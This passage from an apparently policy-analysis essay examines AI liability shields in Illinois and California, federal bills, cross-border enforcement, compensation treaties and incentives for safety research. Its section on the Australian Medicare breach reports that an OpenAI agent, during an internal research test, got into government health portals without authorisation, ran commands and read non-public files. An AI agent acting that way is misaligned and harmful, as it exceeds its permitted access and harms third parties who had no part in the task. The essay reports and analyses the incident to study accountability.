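OpenAI changed its position in May. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* reports that OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that the company did not support the liability protection. She said OpenAI had backed the bill as a step towards consistent national standards and had been "silent" on the liability protection, which some people mistook for an endorsement.

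This explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill's text. SB 3444 requires developers to publish the protocol and the report only as conditions for the shield, so without the shield there would be almost nothing left to support. The bill's sponsor had also described it as "an initiative of OpenAI", according to Transformer.

The Illinois General Assembly's official history, *SB3444* (2026), shows no vote on the bill. Senators extended its committee deadline several times, then sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May. BillTrack50 (2026) recorded no further action by July. The bill could still return before the legislature's term ends in January 2027, but that looks unlikely.

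Illinois instead enacted SB 315, the audit law that grew out of SB 3261 and that both companies endorsed. As introduced, SB 3261 would also have made developers liable for a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress, but SB 315 creates no new right to sue. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026), a separate bill from Senator Mary Edly-Allen, would let people sue developers over defective designs, inadequate warnings and broken promises about a product.

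### How California's SB 813 lost its shield

California considered a more carefully designed liability shield. Under the first version of Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, private organisations approved by the attorney general would have certified AI models. Except in cases of intentional misconduct, a developer could have defeated a claim for injury or property damage by showing that its model was certified when the harm occurred. This would have given developers a reason to keep meeting the certifier's standards after release.

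The California Senate Judiciary Committee objected in its analysis of that version, *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), that immunity makes companies less careful and leaves injured people to bear losses they did not cause. The committee also found the checks on certifiers weak. Each applicant would audit its own independence from the AI industry, and the attorney general could not modify the applicant's plan. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier. The attorney general could revoke a certifier's approval if a model it had certified caused significant harm, but by then the victims would already have lost their claims.

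Legislators later replaced the complete defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which collects the successive drafts, shows that this presumption was also removed. The presumption might have mattered less than it seems, because a claimant suing for negligence already has to prove that the developer was careless.

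Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The final law requires a state agency to set up a system for approving expert auditors by 2028, but developers do not have to use them. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the only provision that helps developers in court, under which an audit that follows the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a suit over harm caused by AI. The final law therefore lacks the earlier shield from liability, and an unfavourable audit could help the claimant.

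Suppose claimants would ordinarily have a 60% chance of winning against a developer that skipped the $50 million precaution, so its expected liability is $120 million. The table shows how a certificate or audit that did not require the precaution might affect this figure under each version. (The chances are invented.)

| Version of SB 813 | Chance that claimants win | Expected liability without the precaution | Does the developer take the precaution? |
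|---|---|---|---|
| Complete defence | 0% | $0 | No |
| Rebuttable presumption of care | 40% | $80 million | Yes |
| Audit as evidence, as enacted | 55% | $110 million | Yes |

An undemanding certificate does much less damage when a court can look behind it.

### Proposals in Congress

A federal law could change liability in every state at once, and it could also override state law (*pre-emption*). Pre-empting only state rules on AI safety would remove fines such as California's but leave ordinary lawsuits in place. If Congress also pre-empted tort claims without creating a federal claim to replace them, the collectable share would fall to zero.

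Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would give developers narrow protection from lawsuits over errors their models make when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use them to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish information about the model and its known limitations and keep that information up to date. The Act would not protect developers from liability for recklessness or deliberate misconduct. It is easier to defend than SB 3444, because a doctor can check the model's advice and remains liable for malpractice. But a doctor cannot detect every hidden fault, and the developer would have less reason to remove those faults.

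Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley took the opposite approach in September 2025 with the AI LEAD Act. It would classify AI systems as products and let injured people, states and the federal government sue developers in federal court. This would settle whether ChatGPT is a product, which OpenAI is contesting in California. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft from March 2026 would also expand product liability, impose a duty of care on developers and repeal Section 230. Repeal would have a limited effect on chatbots because the Section 230 defence already fits generated text poorly. Developers could still rely on the First Amendment.

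| Proposal | Effect on the collectable share | Does it override state law? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 | Lowers it to zero for careless developers in many disasters | No; it changes Illinois law and would lapse if federal rules overlapped with it | Stalled without a vote |
| California SB 813 | Little change; an audit can help either side | No | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 |
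| RISE Act | Lowers it for errors in professional work | Yes, for the claims it bars | Introduced; not enacted |
| AI LEAD Act | Raises it | Only where state law conflicts; states could protect people more | Introduced; not enacted |
| Blackburn's draft | Raises it | In part | Draft; not enacted |

Senators have also discussed a broader duty of care for developers, and a House draft from October 2026 would make it easier to sue them. A duty of care would matter most in cases like the Tumbler Ridge shooting, where it is unclear whether OpenAI owed the victims one. But a federal duty could leave victims worse off if it replaced stronger claims under state law.

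### The case for a shield

Supporters of liability shields worry that juries will punish developers that did nothing wrong. Suppose a developer takes the $50 million precaution, which leaves a 1% chance of the $10 billion harm, and a jury would wrongly find it careless 40% of the time. Its expected liability is $40 million, so the expected cost of releasing the model, including the precaution, is $90 million. If the release would earn only $80 million, the developer cancels it.

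That would be a serious loss if the model were worth $500 million to society, because society would have gained $350 million after subtracting the $50 million precaution and the remaining $100 million of expected harm. If the law shielded developers that had taken the precaution, the developer would pay only the $50 million and would release the model. This is Schwartzstein and Shleifer's argument for protecting firms that comply with good standards. It is especially relevant to medical and scientific uses of AI, whose benefits may go mostly to people other than the developer.

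A liability shield can also reward verified care. A company that knows exactly which tests it must pass can budget for them, while one that must satisfy future juries may spend on legal defences instead of safety. Smaller developers might benefit most because they can't afford years of litigation.

Dean Ball, a policy writer who advised the White House on AI in 2025, develops this idea in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. The government would authorise and oversee private bodies, which would certify developers that chose to join. Certification would protect developers from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models. SB 813's original liability shield was similar but not limited to misuse.

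Ball also prefers contract to tort for allocating AI risks. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model can negotiate over its accuracy, its testing and who pays for mistakes. The two sides know more about the product than a jury would, and they can settle these questions before anyone gets hurt. The hospital can pay for more protection if it wants it, while a business with a harmless use for the model can choose a cheaper contract.

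This is a good argument for risks that fall on customers with some bargaining power. It does not solve the problem of external risk, because a stranger whose electricity fails after an AI-assisted attack never had a chance to negotiate. Contracts can help strangers indirectly if those strangers can sue the deployer and the developer has promised the deployer to cover such claims. But tort law must first make the deployer liable, and so far developers have made only narrow promises.

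### The case against a shield

A liability shield moves the cost of an accident from the developer to victims, their insurers or taxpayers, who usually cannot make the model safer. The Price-Anderson Act also limits what nuclear operators owe, but it guarantees victims about $16.3 billion after a reactor accident, whereas SB 3444 would not have guaranteed victims any compensation.

A liability shield, like negligence, lets developers release models that are not worth their risk, because they do not pay for the harm that remains after they take the required precautions. If the shield is based on a fixed list, it also rewards developers only for the precautions listed, whereas strict liability rewards any precaution that works. A shield weakens the other tools too, because insurance premiums stop reflecting the risk, as Weil and Arnold warned, and safety reports become less useful to victims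 if they cannot use them in court.

Mistaken verdicts are a problem, but a complete shield from liability is a crude solution. Judges can overturn verdicts that the evidence does not support, and a legislature could limit damages for developers that took specified precautions. With such a limit, victims would still get some compensation, and developers would still have some reason to do more than the rules require.

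### When a shield preserves the incentive to take care

A shield can preserve most of the incentive if a developer has to take worthwhile precautions to qualify. In the running example, the standard would have to require the $50 million precaution or a test that only a developer with equally good safeguards could pass. If publishing a $1 million report is enough to qualify, the developer will publish the report and skip the $50 million precaution.

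Someone must also check compliance. Let d be the chance that a developer that skipped the precaution would lose its shield after an accident, and s the collectable share once the shield is gone. If a developer that takes the precaution owes nothing, it will do so when

d × s × 0.02 × $10 billion ≥ $50 million

so d × s must be at least 25%. A developer that could pay the whole $10 billion needs to face a 25% chance of losing the shield. For one with $4 billion, the chance must be 62.5%. The $2 billion developer would skip the precaution even if it were certain to lose the shield, so it would need compulsory insurance or a fine as well.

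Audits before release can raise d, and so can lawsuits if claimants can obtain the developer's records. A good shield would therefore make the developer prove that it had met the standard, and would let claimants see the evidence before a judge could dismiss their case. This would keep some of the legal costs that shields aim to remove, but a court that accepted a certificate without question would rely entirely on the certifier.

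Finally, the standard must be updated as the technology changes. Suppose that, after release, engineers discover a $20 million safeguard that would cut the remaining risk from 1% to 0.5%, preventing $50 million of expected harm. Under negligence, a developer that could pay the whole $10 billion in damages would adopt it to avoid $100 million of expected liability. A developer with a permanent shield would save nothing in damages by adopting it. The shield should therefore expire unless the developer renews it by meeting current standards, and a newly discovered danger should trigger an earlier review. SB 3444 had no expiry date for a model's protection, and its exemption for similar models could have let a developer rely on old tests after better ones became available.

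## The Australian Medicare breach and harms outside the developer's country

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. OpenAI was running an internal test that required the agent to research medical spending. The agent did little damage, but the victim was a foreign government that had no part in the test. If victims abroad cannot make a developer pay for such harm, the developer has less reason to prevent it.

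### What OpenAI knew and when it told Australia

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. The agent lacked the usual safeguards on OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get private data from another health agency, then found a way to run commands on the Medicare portal's server without a password. It read parts of the site's program files and created a small test file. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. The portal was one of at least four Australian government websites that OpenAI's agents breached, according to TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026).

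After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed its past tests, and by 12 August it had recorded the breach internally. It told Australia 29 days later, on 10 September, by emailing a public inbox for reporting security flaws. The prime minister's office did not hear about the breach for another nine days. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". New Australian laws give firms 72 hours to disclose an intrusion. But according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament in October that they could choose whether to report breaches by their agents.

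A parliamentary inquiry questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, apologised and said its response was "not good enough" (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). He supported mandatory reporting and promised that OpenAI would notify victims immediately in future. Sam Altman declined to appear, and an Australian committee has no practical way to compel a witness in California to attend.

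### What Australia and affected people could do

Australia's computer-crime law covers acts abroad that have results in Australia, so OpenAI's location would not by itself prevent a prosecution. The lawyer Blaine Hattie explains in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* that a prosecutor would have to prove the company's intent or knowledge. Proving intent would be harder than establishing jurisdiction, as in the Hugging Face case. A prosecutor can sometimes do it by showing that a company's culture tolerated the offence, but that is difficult when the company apparently wanted its agent to behave.

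The Federal Police told parliament that they had not begun an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident. One is to consider a new offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from doing harm (Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026)). Under such an offence, a prosecutor would have to prove something close to negligence instead of intent. The government also plans to create a regulator that can impose significant penalties, and to introduce legislation in 2027.

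The government could have sued for the cost of its investigation, though it would have faced the same doubts as Hugging Face about recovering purely financial losses. Individuals had even less to claim. Bridges and Schilling, in *Investigations, Class Actions And Sanctions*, describe what followed the theft of 9.7 million people's data from the insurer Medibank in 2022. Victims can complain to the privacy commissioner, who can order compensation, and bring a class action. Both routes depend on a leak of personal information, and in that case they were used against Medibank, which held the data. If an OpenAI agent had copied patients' records, the most obvious defendant would have been the Australian agency, and taxpayers might have paid.

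### From an Australian injury to an American bank account

If an agent deletes an Australian hospital's records next time, the hospital will first need a court with jurisdiction over the developer. Australian courts can generally hear a claim against a foreign company over damage suffered in Australia. If the developer ignored the case, the court could rule in its absence, but an American court might later decide that Australia had no jurisdiction by American standards. Under those standards, jurisdiction usually depends on whether the company deliberately directed its conduct at the place. A developer could say that the agent chose the hospital's website and that the test had nothing to do with the developer's Australian sales.

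The court must also decide which country's law applies. Australian courts use the law of the place where the wrong occurred, which is not always where the victim suffered. In *Voth v. Manildra Flour Mills* (1990), an Australian company lost money because of an accountant's alleged carelessness in Missouri, and Australia's High Court held that the wrong occurred in Missouri. On that reasoning, Californian law could govern a careless test in San Francisco. But in *Dow Jones v. Gutnick* (2002), the High Court let a businessman sue in Australia over an article stored on an American server, because readers had downloaded it in Australia.

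Most of the evidence would be abroad, including the developer's logs of what the agent did and internal messages showing what staff knew. An American federal court can order a company to hand over evidence for a foreign case, but it may refuse. The hospital must also discover that it has a case. Australia learned of the Medicare breach only because OpenAI reported it, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that investigators would examine why the government's own systems had missed it.

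Finally, the hospital has to collect the money. No treaty in force obliges American courts to enforce Australian judgments. The United States signed a 2019 convention on enforcing foreign judgments but does not appear to have ratified it. California normally enforces foreign awards of damages under its own statute if the foreign proceedings were fair. The statute excludes fines, so Australia's new regulator could probably collect a penalty only from money or property within its reach.

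Speech claims face a further barrier. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* gives the example of an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a bribery scandal. He did not sue, but if he had won in Australia, a 2010 American law would have barred American courts from enforcing the judgment unless it was consistent with Section 230 and either Australian law protected speech as much as the First Amendment does or OpenAI would also have lost under American law.

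A victim can be unlikely to collect damages even with a good chance of getting past each obstacle. If the hospital had an 80% chance of getting past each of the four obstacles, and these chances were independent, it would collect only 41% of the time. At that rate, strict liability would not make the developer take the $50 million precaution.

### Suing in the developer's home courts

Foreign victims can avoid some of these problems by suing where the developer is based. Victims of the Tumbler Ridge school shooting in Canada, for example, have sued OpenAI in California. A court there has clear authority over the company, can order it to produce documents, and can enforce a judgment against its assets.

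But American courts can send a case elsewhere if they think another country is a more suitable place to hear it. In *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981), which arose from an air crash in Scotland, the Supreme Court held that a foreign claimant's choice of an American court deserves less weight than a local claimant's. Ten years later, in *Stangvik v. Shiley*, California's supreme court let a judge halt claims by Norwegian and Swedish families over heart valves made in California, so that Scandinavian courts could hear them. A developer could ask for its case to be moved in the same way, perhaps in return for accepting the foreign court's jurisdiction. The move would harm victims less if the developer also promised to pay the foreign judgment.

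Moving a lawsuit to another country can still reduce what a company pays. After a gas leak at an American-controlled pesticide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people in 1984, India sued the parent company, Union Carbide, in New York. The judge sent the case to India, where the company settled for $470 million, less than a sixth of the more than $3 billion India had sought. The move may not explain that gap, because settlements also depend on other things, such as each side's chance of winning. But damages for lost earnings are usually lower in poorer countries, so even a developer that pays every judgment has a weaker financial reason to protect people there.

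A victim whose case stays in California must pay to litigate there and risks losing because of defences under American law. A liability shield such as Illinois's SB 3444 could also bar claims by foreigners, who had no vote on it.

### The pricing gap

Suppose that only 30% of the $10 billion harm in the running example would fall on people who could collect damages, and that the developer could pay them in full. Under strict liability, the developer expects to pay $60 million in damages without the $50 million precaution and $30 million with it. The precaution would save $30 million in expected damages, which is less than it costs, so the developer doesn't take it. People who cannot collect then bear an extra $70 million of expected harm.

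Negligence does better in this case because a careful developer would owe nothing, so the precaution would save it the whole $60 million. But the advantage disappears if claimants who can reach the developer have only a 60% chance of winning, because the precaution then saves $36 million.

Separate national systems could give the developer the right incentive if every country collected for its own victims. A country that suffered 5% of the harm would add only $5 million to what the developer saves by taking the precaution, but the developer pays for the precaution only once, so ten such countries together would justify it. The incentive falls short because some countries cannot collect.

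The developer's own government could close the gap with regulation, but it may not want to. If 30% of the harm falls at home, a government that counts only domestic harm values a $50 million precaution at $30 million and does not require it. If it instead sets a tax or fine equal to the expected domestic harm, the precaution again saves the developer only $30 million.

A government that counts only its own citizens' interests has even less reason to let foreigners sue. Without foreign liability, the developer skips the precaution and its country bears $60 million of expected harm. With full liability to everyone, the developer spends $50 million on the precaution and must compensate domestic victims for the $30 million they still lose and foreigners for the $70 million they still lose. The country's total cost is then $150 million, $90 million more than without foreign liability. Foreigners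 gain $140 million, so the world is $50 million better off, but the government that must pass the law represents the country that loses.

A country with victims but no developers may instead demand too much safety, because foreign shareholders bear the cost. But its own people could also lose access to useful models.

### Market access and local assets

A country with a weak position in foreign courts can still put pressure on a developer that wants to do business in that country. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy. OpenAI restored the service about a month later, after adding privacy notices and an age check. The EU AI Act's fines also depend on developers wanting to do business in the EU.

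The developer will leave a market if staying costs more than the market is worth. Meta did something similar in Canada in 2023, when it blocked news on its platforms rather than pay publishers under a new law. Suppose the $10 billion harm would fall entirely on one foreign country, where the developer expects future profits worth $2 billion and has no other assets. Suppose also that its home courts will not enforce that country's judgment. The developer would leave rather than pay more than $2 billion. For that country, even a trillion-dollar company is then like the judgment-proof developer in the running example, and the precaution saves the company only $20 million.

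The country would do better to demand the precaution in advance. A developer would spend $50 million to keep a market worth $2 billion. The country can therefore use market access more effectively to enforce a safety rule than to collect damages after a catastrophe, if it knows which precautions to require and can check that developers take them.

If an AI company owns property in a country, a court there can seize it. When Australia announced the Medicare breach, OpenAI and Anthropic had partnerships with proposed data centres that were awaiting government clearance. As TimesLIVE notes, planning authorities could now take more account of whether the companies benefit the community. But a partner may own the building and the computers, leaving little for the AI company's creditors to claim. The government also wants the investment, and HeadTopics' *Australia AI Security Review Mandates Incident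 Reporting and Local Datacenters* points out that threatening executives with prison could discourage companies from building there. Australia would also have to withstand pressure from the United States, which has criticised Australian rules for technology companies as censorship.

A regulator has much less power over a company with no local business. For example, the American company Clearview AI built a facial recognition database from photos on the internet. French, Italian and Greek regulators each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview has no office in the EU, called the Dutch decision unenforceable, and does not appear to have paid.

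### The EU's new product liability law

When a manufacturer is outside the EU, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive lets victims also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. Victims can generally enforce a judgment in any member state. The directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects and treats software as a product, including AI that people use over the internet. EU countries must apply it to products that enter the market after 9 December 2026.

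The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. A court can order the defendant to disclose evidence if the claim is plausible, and presume that the product was defective if the defendant refuses. It can also presume a defect or causation when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or causal link is likely. The previous directive let countries set a cap of at least €70 million on a manufacturer's total liability for injuries from identical products. The new one removes that option, which matters for a model with millions of identical copies.

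Even so, a local defendant may not have enough money to pay damages. An importer that sells other goods may be rich, but a representative could be a firm with a few staff. If the developer has promised to reimburse its representative, the representative can pass on the cost. Otherwise, it has a reason to refuse risky clients.

The directive also leaves out much of the external risk from AI. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and loss of data that they do not use for work at all. A hospital company could not use it to recover the cost of deleted patient records. The directive would not cover a breach like the Medicare one in Europe either, because OpenAI had not put the agent on the market.

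Suppose another 20% of the harm in the running example falls in the EU, half on individuals and half on businesses. If the directive lets all the individuals collect, the collectable share rises from 30% to 40%, and the developer still doesn't take the precaution. If the businesses could collect too, the share would reach 50% and the developer would take it.

A second EU law, the AI Liability Directive proposed in 2022, might have helped businesses. It would have made it easier to get evidence about high-risk AI and to prove that a careless company caused the harm. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Opponents had argued that it would add another layer of rules to the AI Act and the product directive. Without it, a harmed business has to rely on national negligence law, which varies between the 27 member states.

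### Open-weight models and relocation

A developer that publishes a model's weights can affect a country without selling anything there. If the developer has no customers, staff or property in the country, the government cannot threaten its sales or seize its assets. The government also cannot effectively ban the model, because people can copy the weights from one another. The developer may therefore have to pay for almost none of the harm its model causes there.

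Victims may still be able to sue whoever used the model. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* describes a hypothetical company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open American model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the local company's responsibility is fairly clear, but the American developer's is not. Similarly, the EU directive exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a business that puts such software in its own product is liable for the result. This gives deployers a reason to choose safer models, but it doesn't stop a criminal from downloading the weights and attacking a hospital.

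Exempting open-source developers from liability is partly justified because they may earn very little from a model that thousands of researchers and small companies use. Full liability could therefore stop them from releasing models whose benefits exceed their harm. The case for an exemption is weakest when a model poses a serious risk of catastrophe, since the developer collects little of the benefit but can still choose whether to publish. A court cannot recall the weights once they are public, so testing before release matters more for these models, and only the developer's own country can reliably require it.

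A developer's home country may fear losing it. Suppose the country's safety rules cost a developer $100 million and moving abroad costs $60 million. The developer would leave if the rules applied only to companies based there. If they applied to every model sold in the country, moving would save nothing unless the developer also gave up those sales. Liability that depends on where the product is sold or where the victim is located is therefore harder to escape than liability that depends on where the company is based. Frontier developers are also difficult to move because they rely on specialised staff and large data centres, and the new country may have its own rules. Moving could be fairly easy for a small team that publishes model weights.

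### How treaties handle harm across borders

Governments already have treaties on compensation for some kinds of cross-border accident. These treaties deal with several of the obstacles the Australian hospital would face, but they provide little money compared with the harm in the running example.

| Regime | Who pays | Money available for one accident | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris and Brussels nuclear conventions | The operator, then governments | At least €700 million from the operator; €1.5 billion in total | No major accident has tested them |
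| Oil pollution conventions | The shipowner and its insurer, then companies that receive oil | About $280 million, or $1 billion in countries that joined an additional fund | More than 150 spills |
| Space Liability Convention | The government responsible for the launch | No limit | One well-known claim, which settled for C$3 million |

The nuclear liability conventions make the operator strictly liable, require it to have insurance or other financial security, and normally send all claims to courts in the country where the accident happened. Other members must enforce the judgments. These rules settle jurisdiction and enforcement in advance, but only between countries that join. The Soviet Union belonged to neither of the main conventions when Chernobyl exploded in 1986, and it paid no compensation to other countries. European governments compensated their own farmers for contaminated crops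 and livestock. The United States belongs to a separate convention, and its Price-Anderson system provides far more money than the European conventions do.

The oil regime has been more successful at paying victims. Member countries must bar large tankers from trading at their ports without a certificate of insurance, so even ships from non-member countries need cover. Victims can sue the insurer directly. If the insurance runs out, they can claim from a fund financed by companies that receive large quantities of oil by sea. But the damage from a large spill can exceed what the regime pays. After the tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, the regime provided about €172 million, while Spain's supreme court later put the damage at more than €1.5 billion. When Spain tried to collect more from the ship's London insurer, the insurer fought the claim in the English courts.

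Large tanker spills fell from about 25 a year in the 1970s to about two a year in the 2010s, but it is hard to tell how much the oil regime contributed, because governments also required double hulls and inspected ships more closely over the same period. A liability limit of $1 billion would give the developer in the running example little reason to take the precaution, which would save it only $10 million.

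The Space Liability Convention requires a government to pay, without proof of fault, for damage on the ground from objects launched by its country, including private ones. In 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. The clean-up cost about C$14 million. Canada claimed C$6 million, and in 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay half of that. Under the convention, a commission can decide disputed claims, but its decision is binding only if both governments agree.

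Making governments liable for harm abroad would address the home government's bias. In the running example, a government that had to pay for the 70% of harm that falls abroad would count the full $100 million benefit of the precaution and require it. If it expected to settle for half of the foreign harm, it would count $65 million and still require the precaution. But if it expected to pay for only about a fifth of the foreign harm, the share of Canada's clean-up costs that the Soviet Union covered, it would count $45 million and would not require the precaution.

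### Adapting these treaties to AI

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* examines which parts of such regimes could work for AI. It favours strict liability, concentrating responsibility on a defined party, and shared funds. One of its models is the no-fault programme for injuries from Covid vaccines supplied through Covax, the international vaccine-sharing scheme. People could receive compensation without proving that a manufacturer was careless, even in countries with weak courts. Another is a layered system in which private insurers pay first, national funds pay next and governments guarantee the rest.

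The paper sorts risks by complexity and how long a response takes. A chatbot's mistake may have one identifiable victim, while an attack on infrastructure may need an immediate response from several governments, and damage to public knowledge may accumulate for years. AI can cause all of these harms, so one fund is unlikely to suit them all. A no-fault fund seems most promising for modest injuries with clear victims, especially in countries where people cannot afford to sue.

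The paper also argues that, although governments had good reason to support vaccines in a pandemic, paying for accidents caused by commercial AI would leave taxpayers with the losses while developers keep the profits. Developers could finance the fund instead, but a flat levy would reward care only weakly, as the levy on American nuclear operators does. To reward it more strongly, the levy would have to vary with each developer's safety record, or the fund would have to recover money from careless developers.

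The paper does not propose a specific institution, on the grounds that competition between countries is likely to obstruct agreement, so it is more useful as a list of design choices than as a plan. The hardest choice is how to persuade the countries with the leading developers to join a treaty. Oil-importing countries can enforce insurance rules at their ports, and countries with nuclear reactors may need compensation from one another. But a government whose companies create most of the AI risk gains much less from a treaty, unless it also fears harm from foreign models.

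Countries that buy AI could start by agreeing among themselves to admit only developers that carry insurance, report incidents promptly and promise to obey judgments of the courts where harm occurs. Developers would have more reason to accept these conditions because the countries together would offer a larger market than any one alone. The conditions could cover internal tests like the one that reached Medicare, but they would give these countries no leverage over a developer that gave its weights away and sold nothing.

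## Whether liability favours product fixes over catastrophic-risk research

A developer has a reason to concentrate its safety work on the harms it expects to pay for. Families can sue over a death linked to a chatbot, and after several did, developers added parental controls, age checks and helpline messages. But hardly anyone could collect damages for a worldwide catastrophe. Lawsuits might therefore make products safer but do little for research on catastrophic risks, or even draw people and computing power away from it.

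### Rewarding one task out of two

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains how rewarding one task can damage another. One of its examples is a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill pupils in basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests did not measure well. Both predictions can be right if the two kinds of teaching compete for a teacher's time.

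Suppose a school can measure basic skills perfectly and higher-level thinking not at all. The best reward for basic skills is then

B₁ − d × B₂

where B₁ is the value of a little more effort on basic skills, B₂ is the value of a little more effort on higher-level thinking, and d is how much effort moves away from the second task for each unit added to the first. When d is positive, the school should pay less for test results than they are worth, and possibly nothing. When the two tasks help each other, d is negative and the school should pay more. Holmstrom and Milgrom use similar reasoning to explain why home renovation contracts rarely reward builders for finishing on time. Such a reward would encourage builders to neglect courtesy and attention to detail, which a homeowner cannot easily measure.

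Liability rewards a developer for preventing harms that courts can measure and charge for. Suppose a developer has another $1 million to spend on safety. Product fixes would prevent $3 million of harm, all of which the developer would otherwise have to pay for. Research on catastrophic risks would prevent $20 million of expected harm, but only 5% of that could be collected from the developer, so the research would save it only $1 million. The developer chooses the product fixes, although the research would prevent nearly seven times as much harm. It would prefer the research only if more than 15% of the catastrophic harm could be collected from it.

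This comparison explains why a developer might neglect catastrophic risks, but it doesn't show that product lawsuits make the neglect worse. That depends on d, the share of each extra dollar for product fixes that comes out of catastrophic-risk research. Each extra dollar for product fixes prevents $3 of harm, and each dollar taken from research allows $20 of harm, so stronger product liability increases total expected harm if d is above 0.15. There appear to be no public figures for d at any AI developer.

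Even $1 million may overstate the developer's saving, because research often helps competitors. If five developers used the results and each accounted for an equal share of the $20 million in prevented harm, the one that paid for the research would save only $200,000.

A developer can also reduce its payouts without preventing any harm. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who improved her performance rating by giving her pupils the test answers. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, describes something similar in cyber insurance, where insurers have sometimes provided lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the breached company. This avoided creating evidence of negligence, but the company learned less about how to prevent the next breach. If spending $1 million on lawyers saved a developer $4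 million in expected payouts, it would choose the lawyers over both the product fixes and the research.

Trout proposes requiring disclosure and assigning liability more clearly. He cites the American workers' compensation laws of the 1910s, which made employers responsible for workplace injuries. Insurers then sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. This is encouraging for product safety, because injuries to users are also fairly frequent and countable. It is weaker evidence about catastrophes, which an insurer may never have seen.

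### Which safety work pays for itself

The table ranks five kinds of safety work by how much of their benefit a developer would recover through lower damages. The rankings are rough judgments based on who could sue and what they could prove.

| Kind of work | Harm it mainly prevents | Share of the benefit that is collectable | Other reasons to do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis handling, such as recognising suicidal users | Injury to identifiable users | Highest, though causation is disputed | Publicity; laws on companion chatbots |
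| Monitoring of agents | Break-ins, deleted data, loss of control | Moderate for small incidents, low for catastrophes | Customers want agents they can trust |
| Security against theft of models | Attacks by people using stolen models | Low | Protects the developer's own property |
| Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model | Hidden faults of many kinds | Low | Can help engineers correct ordinary errors |
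| Alignment research, which aims to make advanced models reliably do what people intend | Loss of control over future models | Lowest | Can make present models more useful |

A low collectable share does not always mean low spending. For example, a developer has a strong reason to spend on security even if nobody could sue over what a thief did with its best model, because it would lose a commercial advantage worth billions if the model were stolen.

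Interpretability research may increase a developer's legal risk. If its researchers learned to trace harmful answers to particular faults, claimants would find it easier to prove a defect. A developer that fears lawsuits could therefore have a reason to avoid this research, unless it intends to correct the faults it finds.

### When the two kinds of work do not compete

Some controls reduce both harm to customers and catastrophic risk. The same monitoring system might stop an agent from deleting a customer's files and from breaking into a power company. Suppose $1 million spent on monitoring prevents $2.8 million of harm to customers and $10 million of catastrophic harm. If the developer would have paid damages for all of the customer harm but only 5% of the catastrophic harm, monitoring saves it $3.3 million, so it chooses monitoring over the product fixes that save $3 million. Product liability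 then provides most of the incentive for a control that also reduces catastrophic risk.

Work on sycophancy may be another example. Families blame ChatGPT's flattery for encouraging users' delusions, so reducing it is a product fix. Reducing it is also a small alignment problem, since developers are trying to train a model to be honest when people would rather hear something else. But engineers learn almost nothing about controlling an advanced agent from adding a parental control or a helpline message.

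The two kinds of work also do not compete if the safety budget grows. A developer with plenty of money can fund every project that saves more than it costs, so an extra product fix need not displace any research. Anthropic is growing fast enough to pay for both. Its revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

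Computing power and skilled researchers are harder to obtain than money. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that Anthropic's draft prospectus described safety research as competing with model development for all three. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, quotes the company describing its computing power as "a single, fungible pool", which it divides among research, model development, customers and internal use. Gan's model therefore takes computing power for extra safety research from customers or from work on more capable models. If developers also take the computing power they need to respond to product lawsuits from those uses, catastrophic-risk research may lose little. Lawsuits are more likely to divert staff from that research, because the same senior staff may have to deal with a lawsuit and decide what the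 safety researchers do next.

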